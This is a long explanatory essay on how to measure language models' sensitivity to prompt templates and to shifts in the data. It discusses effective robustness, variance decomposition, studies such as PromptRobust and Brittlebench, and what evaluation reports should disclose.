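Some developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, advise users to leave out examples, as DeepSeek does for R1. Cheng and colleagues found that examples rarely improved recent models' accuracy on arithmetic problems. Both the advice and the finding concern performance, and lower accuracy with examples would not by itself show that a model had become more or less sensitive to format.

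Reasoning models can still be sensitive to the examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues found that example order affected GPT-5-nano and the small distilled DeepSeek model. If examples do not improve a reasoning model's accuracy, a clear zero-shot instruction may therefore give steadier results overall, even if examples make the model slightly less sensitive to the template. Testing this would require several templates, several sets of examples, an output limit long enough for the model to finish its reasoning, and scoring based on the final answer.

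## Robustness to unfamiliar and altered inputs

A zero-shot model whose accuracy changes with the template may still be accurate when the texts change. Researchers call a change in the data, such as from film reviews to tweets, a distribution shift. Texts like those a classifier trained on are in-distribution, and other texts are out-of-distribution. The shift is natural if the new texts come from another source and synthetic if someone made them by editing existing ones.

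In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly, if at all.

### Shortcuts in a training set

A fine-tuned classifier can learn patterns that hold only in its own dataset. In natural language inference, for example, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, most pairs of sentences that share many words have the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier can exploit this by comparing words. A classifier that used only this shortcut would score 50% on the HANS test set.

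Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give another example from SNLI in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. In that dataset, the word "cat" is a sign of contradiction. A classifier whose training data lacks the word cannot learn this false rule. A zero-shot model has no labelled SNLI items to learn it from, unless its earlier training data contained them.

A fine-tuned classifier has learned the task and the answer format from thousands of examples, so it relies on the template much less than a zero-shot model does. Changing the template is therefore mainly a risk for the zero-shot model. The fine-tuned classifier is at greater risk than the zero-shot model when the dataset is new.

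A developer can still fit a zero-shot prompt to one dataset by choosing the instruction that scores best on it. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) argues that instructions chosen for average accuracy can be brittle, and proposes a search that also accounts for unfavourable shifts. On tasks whose phrasing tends to change between selection and testing, the search raised accuracy from 93% to 99% for sentiment and from 46% to 55% for rhymes.

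### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Suppose a zero-shot model and a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews both sort reviews into two classes. On film reviews, the zero-shot model scores 62% and the fine-tuned classifier 92%. On restaurant reviews, they score 58% and 80%.

The absolute drop is the original accuracy minus the new accuracy. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the original accuracy. A third measure is the absolute drop divided by the original margin above chance, which is 12 points for the zero-shot model and 42 for the fine-tuned one.

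| Measure | Zero-shot, 62% to 58% | Fine-tuned, 92% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 4 points | 12 points |
| Relative drop | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Share of the margin above chance lost | 33% | 29% |

The zero-shot model looks more robust by the first two measures and less robust by the third. Its small drop may partly be a floor effect.

Taori and colleagues addressed this problem with a measure called effective robustness. It compares a model's accuracy on the new data with the accuracy that other models' results would predict:

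effective robustness = acc_new − β(acc_original)

The function β is a baseline trend, fitted to many ordinary models tested on both datasets. The trend is usually close to a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

where w and b come from the fit. In the invented case, suppose the trend passes through the fine-tuned classifier's two scores and through 50% on both datasets, because a model that guesses on one will guess on the other. Then b is 0 and w is 0.568. The trend predicts 56.9% for a model that scores 62% on film reviews, so the zero-shot model's effective robustness is only 1.1 points. With 1,000 restaurant reviews, the standard error of its accuracy would be 1.6 points, so the advantage could be noise. A trend through 70% and 60% instead of the chance level would predict 54.6%, which gives an effective robustness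 of 3.4 points. The result depends considerably on the baseline.

A model with high effective robustness can still be the worse choice. The fine-tuned classifier, for example, is still 22 points more accurate on restaurant reviews. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data that a training method produces. On one set of video frames, image classifiers trained to withstand small deliberate changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate on those frames on average.

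None of these measures separates the effect of unfamiliar data from the effect of harder data. A researcher can separate them by fine-tuning another classifier on the new data. If a classifier trained on restaurant reviews scores 86% on them, about half of the film classifier's 12-point drop comes from restaurant reviews being harder and half from its training on film reviews. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses this comparison on 192 shifts constructed from real user prompts.

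### Zero-shot models on unfamiliar data

In 2022, zero-shot models appeared to have a clear advantage under natural shifts. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models that answered questions about a passage. They used SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, as the original data and 15 other datasets as the new data. They scored answers with F1, which here gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer.

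Zero-shot and few-shot models scored well above the trend for fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD items. Training on more items raised the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

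On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with passages from web searches, only GPT-J and OPT-175B kept the zero-shot advantage. On new questions drawn from Wikipedia, hardly any model lost accuracy, so a zero-shot model had little to gain.

Liu and colleagues did not find the same advantage in classification. They tested BERT-base, a small language model, on inference and sentiment datasets, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on items placed in a prompt. Zero-shot accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets was at or below the trend for the fine-tuned versions. They also tested a much larger zero-shot model, text-davinci-001. These results are more relevant to zero-shot classification than those on question answering, although all of these models are now old.

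Other comparisons also weaken the general claim. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) found that fine-tuning on a few examples and putting examples in the prompt generalised about equally well to new domains, with large variation in both. Awadalla and colleagues had found no noticeable benefit from fine-tuning only a small share of a model's parameters, but *SAFT* (2024) reports that updating a few carefully selected parameters consistently outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar data.

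Researchers still consider the loss of robustness from fine-tuning a common problem in image models, and *StarFT* (2025) proposes a way to reduce it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models did well on controlled image datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones.

### The reference dataset can create an advantage

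SQuAD is unfamiliar to a zero-shot model, so if the model scores lower on a second dataset, that mostly shows the second dataset is harder for it. But the fine-tuned models had all trained on SQuAD, which raised their scores on it.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference dataset can change which models appear more robust. They trained some image models on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and others on YFCC, a set of photographs with captions, then tested both groups on ImageNet-V2, a newer version of the ImageNet test set. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the reference dataset, but the ImageNet models had higher effective robustness when YFCC was. Models score relatively poorly on a reference dataset that they did not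 train on, so the baseline predicts a low accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which they can easily exceed.

Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting the new accuracy from both reference datasets:

logit(β(x₁, x₂)) = w₁ × logit(x₁) + w₂ × logit(x₂) + b

The differences between the groups then shrank. In a related test on small images, the effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 to 0.6 points. These results are for images, but the same bias could explain part of the zero-shot advantage that Awadalla and colleagues measured against SQuAD alone.

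### The choice of unfamiliar dataset

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests used new data that was too similar to the original. They fine-tuned Google's T5-large on Amazon product reviews with three classes, then tested it on seven sentiment datasets:

| Test data | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DSC | product reviews | 95.6% |
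| IMDb | film reviews | 92.7% |
| Amazon | product reviews | 90.9% |
| Yelp | reviews | 89.3% |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 75.2% |
| SemEval | tweets | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 47.4% |

The same classifier gains almost five points or loses more than 43, depending on the dataset. It may score higher on DSC and IMDb because those datasets have no neutral reviews. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports a similar case from question answering. T5-11B, trained on questions from Google searches, scored 71.6 on those and 88.8 on SQuAD, which it had not trained on.

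Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark with one original and three unfamiliar datasets for each of five tasks. They found that fine-tuned models did best on the original data when enough training items were available, while large language models with examples in the prompt did better on the unfamiliar data. However, when choosing the unfamiliar datasets, the researchers had preferred those on which their fine-tuned model lost the most accuracy. This selection puts similar fine-tuned models at a disadvantage against language models that were not used to make it.

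BOSS also shows that a single straight-line baseline does not always fit the relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data. On most sentiment datasets, models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the new data, though the gap between the two accuracies widened. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, accuracy first fell as accuracy on the original dataset, MultiNLI, rose, and then recovered. A researcher who fitted a straight line to these results would misjudge models at one end of the range or the other.

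### Examples from another domain

Putting examples in the prompt can bring back some dependence on a particular kind of text. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) took examples from SST-2 and test items from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, or the other way round. The smallest model lost up to 36 points, while the largest lost no more than one. This was a mild shift, though, because both datasets draw on film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes website.

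In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) found that even strong models such as GPT-4 became significantly less accurate when the examples in the prompt were about one subject, such as travel, and the test texts were about another, such as history. A zero-shot prompt avoids this mismatch because it has no examples. Examples that make a model steadier across templates could therefore make it less steady across subjects.

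### ChatGPT on altered and unfamiliar text

Adversarial text is text written or edited to cause errors. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Wang, Hu and colleagues compared it zero-shot with nine other models on adversarial and unfamiliar texts in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT had the lowest "attack success rate" on all six adversarial classification sets, from 18.0% on pairs of possibly duplicate questions to 55.3% on ANLI.

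The figures appear to be ordinary error rates, although their name suggests a loss caused by the alterations. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50% with two classes and 66.7% with three. Without the error rates on the unaltered texts, the results show which model did best on difficult items but not how much the alterations harmed its performance.

The samples were small. On altered SST-2 sentences, ChatGPT's rate was 39.9% and Flan-T5's was 40.5%, a difference of one sentence out of 148. On unfamiliar product reviews, ChatGPT's F1 score of 60.6 only matched that of DeBERTa-L, a much smaller model fine-tuned on natural language inference. On a set of 100 medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, compared with 4.0 for guessing.

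In the more recent *ThinkBench* (2025), every model tested was less accurate on rewritten versions of reasoning problems. GPT-4o's average relative drop across three datasets was 21%.

### Altered instructions with and without examples

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the test items unchanged and altered the instruction, including with misspellings, substituted words, irrelevant additions and rephrasings. For most models, a program searched for alterations that lowered the score, so those results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical typo.

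They measured the relative drop in score for prompts with no examples and with three, averaged over six models and seven methods of alteration. These are the results for prompts that described the task directly:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 43% | 16% |
| Grammatical correctness (CoLA) | 43% | 24% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 31% | 22% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 25% | 18% |
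| Inference (RTE) | 33% | 31% |
| Inference (WNLI) | 36% | 37% |
| All 13 datasets | 33% | 21% |

Prompts that gave the model a role, such as translator, had almost the same averages, 34% and 21%. Zhu and colleagues wrote that few-shot prompts were more robust on every dataset, but WNLI was a slight exception for the direct prompts. WNLI had only 71 items, so that difference means little.

The examples still showed the task and the permitted answers when the instruction was damaged, which probably explains much of their benefit.

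Part of the benefit may come from the form of the answers. On QNLI, a task with two classes, Vicuna-13B's accuracy fell by an average of 87% relative to its starting value, which leaves an accuracy of at most 13%. A model that always named one of the two classes but chose badly would usually score near 50%, so many of Vicuna's replies probably named neither class.

The size of the drop also varied widely between models. It averaged 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama-2-13B and 8% for both Flan-UL2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is probably too low, because Zhu and colleagues tested it with alterations found for ChatGPT instead of searching for new ones.

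Later research has focused on remedies. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) has the model correct errors in the input, then adds guidance suited to the corrected text. It reports only a minor loss in performance compared with unaltered inputs, which suggests that much of the damage is recoverable. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) reports that training a model for robustness on news summaries also helped it handle altered prompts for biomedical summaries. It calls this test "zero-shot" because the model had not been trained on the biomedical dataset, although it had been fine-tuned for summarisation.

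### Data the model has already seen

Texts that look unfamiliar may have been part of a language model's training data, which is often secret. Wang and colleagues chose datasets released in 2022 because they understood ChatGPT's training data to end in 2021. Those datasets have now been public for years, so a current model may have been trained on them. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states as an assumption that its test data were out-of-distribution for the models.

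If a model trained on the supposedly new data, its measured drop in accuracy will be too small and it will look robust. If it trained on the original data, the drop will be too large. ThinkBench found evidence of the second problem in questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Rewriting the questions lowered most models' accuracy much less for the 2024 competition than for a larger set of AIME questions. The paper attributes this to leaked questions from before 2024. Task contamination can distort the comparison in the same way, even if no test item has leaked.

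### Labels that no longer fit

An edit meant to preserve the meaning of a text can change the text's correct class. If "not a dull moment" loses its first word, "negative" becomes the correct answer, but a test that keeps the old label counts it as an error. Suppose a model classifies 95% of altered reviews correctly by their current meaning, and 10% of the alterations have reversed the class. If the model's errors are unrelated to the reversals, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and the nine-point difference would look like a lack of robustness.

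PromptRobust keeps each item's correct label, but an altered instruction may no longer describe the same task. Zhu and colleagues asked people to check the altered instructions, and at least 85% of participants found them acceptable, although some instructions had changed in meaning. Excluding the unacceptable instructions did not change the overall conclusions.

Natural shifts need a similar check, because the new dataset may have more ambiguous texts or more labelling errors. Taori and colleagues used natural image datasets whose labels people had reviewed. They also cite an experiment where people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so the models' drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was not simply due to harder images. For text, *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a relative drop in performance of about 11.5% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, compared with 7.8% for people. Much of the models' drop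 may therefore reflect harder or less clearly labelled texts, though *GLUE-X* also warns that the models may have trained on its datasets.

*aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, measures robustness with 9,592 sentences derived from the SST-2 development set. Some have individual words replaced, such as "do" with "doth", and others are paraphrased in a different style. A model may have learned the original sentences and their labels in training, and a free paraphrase may weaken or reverse the sentiment. To interpret a drop in score, a researcher would need new labels for the altered sentences and results on unaltered sentences that the model is unlikely to have seen.

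## What a zero-shot score can show about a model's fragility

Suppose a model scores 85% on a set of reviews with one zero-shot template and 60% with another. To conclude that the model is fragile, a researcher has to assume that the gap is larger than chance would produce, that both templates give the model the same task and the same information, and that the scoring rule records its answers equally well in both cases.

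The table lists the main rival explanations and a control for each.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | run each template several times on the same items and use a paired test | two runs of one template differ about as much as two templates |
| Missing task information | state the task and the permitted answers in every template, without changing its ending | accuracy varies less between templates |
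| Label bias | count how often the model predicts each class, then correct for a constant preference | templates favour different classes, and the correction reduces the gap |
| Scoring error | rescore the same stored answers with a judge that people have checked | the gap shrinks although the answers are the same |

Only rescoring leaves the model's output unchanged. An added instruction gives the model information, but it also makes the model more likely to write a label word. If accuracy then varies less under string matching, either effect could be the reason. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary both the prompt and the scoring rule in the same experiment.

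### Testing every combination

In a crossed design, the researcher tests the same items under every combination of template, number of examples and scoring rule. Ten templates, two numbers of examples (zero and four) and three scoring rules make 60 conditions. With 500 items and three runs of each prompt, the model writes 30,000 answers. String matching and a judge can both score those answers, while label-probability scoring needs one more computation for each of the 10,000 prompts. The few-shot prompts should also use several sets of examples, the same ones under every template, because results from a single set apply only to that set.

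This design can reveal an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested language models as judges and found an interaction between the choice of judge and the strategy used to prompt it. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and their interaction for 5.6%. When the judges' own prompts were zero-shot, Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges, but under the other strategies its scores were within their range. A researcher who used only that judge with a zero-shot prompt would have judged the answers unusually poor.

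A single run per condition cannot separate the most complex interaction from random noise, so repeated runs are necessary. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has this limitation. It crossed five factors, including the model, the template and the format, which gives 31 possible effects (2⁵ − 1), but it made only one observation per combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, used three runs per combination to avoid the problem.

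*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its reasoning tests to repeat effects, which are shifts in the average of a whole run. Random changes on individual questions would probably fall into the roughly 25% of variance that the study could not explain, so the 1% figure does not show that repeats are unnecessary.

### An invented case with two scoring rules

Suppose a researcher tests one model with ten templates and finds these standard deviations in accuracy:

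| Scoring rule | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 12 points | 4 points |
| Judge validated against people | 2 points | 2 points |

The second row shows that the accuracy of the written answers was just as steady without examples as with them. The examples made the label probabilities steadier, perhaps by showing the model where to put the label word, but there is no sign that they made its classification of the reviews steadier. With only the first row, the researcher would probably have missed this and concluded that examples make the model robust.

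The second row also doesn't show that the model is stable for every use. If a company ranks complaints by the probability of the label "urgent", its results will depend on the quantity that varied by 12 points. Another company's software might accept only the word "positive" or "negative". It would reject "The reviewer enjoyed it", which the judge would give credit for, and neither row measures how often this happens.

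Even for users who read the written answers, an average accuracy that stays at 90% can hide flips on up to 20% of the items. With 200 items, a flip rate of 16% between equally good templates would produce a deviation of 2 points by chance. With 1,000 items, the same deviation would require a flip rate of 80%, which is impossible at 90% accuracy, so the templates would have to differ in quality.

### Dividing up the variance

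A variance decomposition estimates how much each factor and each interaction contributes to the variation in results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For item i, template t, number of examples e and scoring rule s,

Y = μ + Iᵢ + Tₜ + Eₑ + Sₛ + (IT)ᵢₜ + (TE)ₜₑ + (TS)ₜₛ + (ES)ₑₛ + (TES)ₜₑₛ + other item interactions + noise

where μ is the overall mean. T is the part of a template's effect that is the same in all conditions. IT is large when a template helps with some items and harms others. TE describes how examples change the effect of a template, and TS how the scoring rule changes it. TES is needed when examples reduce the template's effect under one scoring rule but not under another, as in the invented case.

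The four standard deviations are not enough to calculate these terms, because the result also depends on whether the same templates do well in each condition. Suppose they do, so that the ten accuracies follow the same pattern everywhere and only the size of the differences changes. The average variance is then (12² + 4² + 2² + 2²) / 4, or 42 squared points:

| Term | Calculation | Variance | Share |
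|---|---|---|---|
| Template | average of the four deviations, squared: 5² | 25 | 60% |
| Template × examples | averages of 7 without and 3 with examples, each 2 from 5: 2² | 4 | 10% |
| Template × scoring rule | averages of 8 for label probability and 2 for the judge, each 3 from 5: 3² | 9 | 21% |
| Template × examples × scoring rule | remainder: 2² | 4 | 10% |

Most of the template term comes from zero-shot label probabilities. Its standard deviation of 5 points makes the template seem to be the main source of variation, but none of the four conditions has a deviation of 5. If the best templates under one scoring rule were the worst under the other, the template term would shrink and its interaction with the scoring rule would grow, even though the four deviations would be the same. A report that gives only each term's share of the variation therefore leaves out the four deviations, which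 readers need.

The decomposition also shows how much a larger test would help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error of an average score. For one model under fixed settings, it reduces to

variance of the average = σ²_item / N + σ²_template / V + σ²_item×template / (N × V) + σ²_noise / (N × V × R)

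with N items, V templates and R runs. Adding items does not reduce the second term. In the invented case, a zero-shot score from label probabilities and one randomly chosen template has a standard error of at least 12 points, however many reviews the researcher tests. Ten templates reduce that minimum to 3.8 points.

Ignoring this term makes large tests look more precise than they are. Messing simulated 95% confidence intervals for Chatbot Arena, which compares models' answers, using one judge and one prompt at a time. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed them around the result for a single judge and prompt. Because a full crossed design is expensive, Messing recommends a small pilot that includes every factor, followed by a larger test that spends most of its budget on the factors with the most variance.

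### Two very different figures for MMLU

Messing decomposed MMLU scores from three models on 200 questions, using four prompt templates. The prompt terms together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates. Messing had excluded a fifth template, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off replies. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%.

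Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute over half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. They divide the variance in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between items' average correctness + average variance within items

and take the second part, as a share of the total, as their measure of brittleness. In the earlier invented grid of ten reviews and three templates, five reviews were right under some templates and wrong under others. Each has a variance of 2/9, so the average within items is 0.111. The total variance is 0.179, which gives a brittleness of 62%, although the three accuracies were 80%, 80% and 70%.

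The two MMLU figures differ largely because changes on individual items mostly cancel out in an average and so contribute little to Messing's figure, whereas Romanou and colleagues count every one. They also included typing errors among their changes and used a single run per prompt, so they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. A benchmark average can therefore be fairly reliable even when a user who rephrases one question gets a different answer.

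When brittleness is measured as a share of variance, it can also be high because few questions are consistently difficult. Romanou and colleagues suggest this is the case for MMLU, where many current models have similar knowledge.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People may take an unstable zero-shot score to mean that the model lacks an ability, that it has the ability but the prompt does not elicit it, or that it will behave unstably for users. In *New Report*, an announcement about statistical methods for AI evaluation, the US standards institute NIST warned that common ways of analysing benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance.

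A low score under one template is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the model does well on new items under another fair template, it has at least some of that ability. To argue that the ability is missing, a researcher must first try seriously to get good answers, using clear instructions, examples, enough room for reasoning and a tolerant scoring rule. Evaluators call this capability elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends choosing prompts on one set of items and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. If the model still fails, the ability may be missing, or the researcher may not have found the right prompt.

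Showing that a prompt fails to elicit an ability requires comparing prompts on the same model, as Pecher and colleagues do with underspecified and instruction templates for MMLU. Success with examples is slightly weaker evidence that the model already had the ability than success with an instruction, because the examples may teach part of the task, such as what a particular company considers urgent. If the invented model had the same high average accuracy in both settings when scored by the judge, its zero-shot prompts would have elicited the ability, and label-probability scoring would have failed to detect it.

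Predicting how a model will behave for users requires testing it with prompts like the ones they write, texts like the ones they submit and the software that will process its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends approximating real use in this way. It also suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. A model may be able to do a task and still behave unstably in a product, so ability and stability need separate evidence.

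### A fault in the model or an artefact of the test

The best argument for treating zero-shot instability as a real fault is that many people use models without supplying examples. Someone who asks a chatbot to sort a message rarely gives it four solved examples first, and cannot be expected to know which separator works best. This is plausible, but Romanou and colleagues do not measure how often users supply examples. Developers have more control over their prompts, but their software often needs an exact label or a fixed data format. A correct answer that the software cannot read is still a failure for them, and a lenient judge would hide it.

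An older experiment suggests how much the written form of a model's answer can change with the format of the prompt. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) put the same content into plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON prompts for only 16% of questions, even with random sampling turned off.

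This figure probably includes differences in wording. The 16k version of the model scored 50.7% with Markdown and 59.4% with JSON. Two unrelated programs with those accuracies would choose the same option about 37% of the time if their errors were spread evenly. Software that parses answers strictly would still have to handle the differences in wording. He et al. found GPT-4 more consistent. Their prompts had a component for examples, and they left the effect of varying the number of examples to future research, so these results do not measure zero-shot fragility.

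Romanou and colleagues provide more recent zero-shot evidence. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, asked the models for the answer letter, and found the worst alteration of each type. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in points, for four of their eight models:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
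|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors are common in real messages, so the first column is evidence that users will encounter a weakness. That column is less relevant to prompt format. The extra characters are the closest of the four to a format change, and they did little harm to the two commercial models. These losses may all be somewhat exaggerated, because Romanou and colleagues picked the worst alteration in each group after a single run.

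Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Examples had mixed effects in the same study. Among six open models, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the ranking less with examples (a correlation of 0.73) than without (0.63 to 0.67), but the largest loss from such characters, 27 points, occurred in a few-shot test.

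On one view, the large spreads in zero-shot scores are an artefact of badly designed tests. Researchers who report the most alarming figures may leave out the permitted answers, compare the probabilities of words that the model would hardly ever write, and report the worst of many templates. Few products work like this. A developer can state the labels, test the prompt before release and reject replies that the software cannot read. Hua and colleagues found that using a judge removed most of the apparent variation for some models, and Messing's four well-specified templates for MMLU gave almost the same accuracy.

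What a zero-shot score shows about a model's fragility depends mainly on how closely the test resembles the model's actual use. The argument that poor scores are artefacts of the test is a convincing reply to the claim that models lack an ability, since better prompts and scoring rules often recover it. The argument is much less convincing for a product that uses the same vague prompt or strict parser as the test. The instability is then a fault of the whole system, and the developer may be able to fix it without changing the model. To call the model itself fragile to format changes, a researcher needs to show that scores still vary across formats with clear instructions, repeated runs and a validated scorer. Recent evidence of such variation is strong for some smaller open models and weak for the best commercial ones.

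### What evaluators report

Evaluators still run the same benchmark in different ways. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared the default GPQA Diamond settings of four software libraries. The newsletter post gives its authors' own views. The temperature in the table controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

| Library | Instruction about the answer | Option markers | Temperature |
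|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | think step by step | (A) | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter | A) | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | give the final answer as a letter | (A) | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | end with "Answer:" and a letter | A) | 0.5 |

None of the four templates in the post contains a solved example. Epoch AI's researchers tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the benchmark's 198 questions. They report that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied by about as much when they repeated the same setup. They concluded that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like this one.

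In its coverage of the analysis, the news site The Decoder attributed the 74–80% range to the configuration and left out the caveat about significance. Readers could easily take the range as evidence of fragility, although sampling noise explains it equally well.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score far more than the prompt does. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6, an open model, ranged from around 80% with some hosts to below 40% with others. The causes included refused requests, which Epoch AI deliberately counted as wrong in this test, and empty or cut-off replies. A researcher who switched hosts and prompt templates at the same time could mistake a technical fault for sensitivity to format.

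Evaluators often disclose too little to explain why their scores for the same model differ. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap, but noted that evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature. Epoch AI says its own database stores the prompt, response and score for every question.

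Developers still use familiar classification benchmarks in their announcements. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version, for GPT-5.4, all released in February or March 2026. It also lists BBQ accuracy for both Claude models. The list does not give the number of examples or the prompt for any of these scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much the developers disclosed or whether the MMLU scores came from comparable tests.

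Published margins of error can also mislead. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three studies in which language models label data, and found that none of the benchmarks separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. Some benchmarks report only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

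### What a report should state

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, the host, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the inference settings, and to keep full logs of what the model received and wrote. To let readers check a claim about zero-shot robustness, a report should state:

- whether the claim concerns the model's ability, the quality of the prompts or the experience of users, and which users;
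- the full text of every template, including any system message, how the researchers chose the templates, and which ones they tried and discarded;
- the number of examples, with their text, order and classes, or an explicit statement that there were none;
- the number and source of the items, the share in each class, and whether the researchers also used these items to choose prompts;
- the model version, host, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit;
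- the exact scoring rule, its treatment of unreadable or cut-off replies, and, for a judge, its instructions and its agreement with people under each template;
- the accuracy for every combination of template, number of examples and scoring rule, with the flip rates between templates and between repeated runs of the same template;
- which sources of variation the margins of error include.
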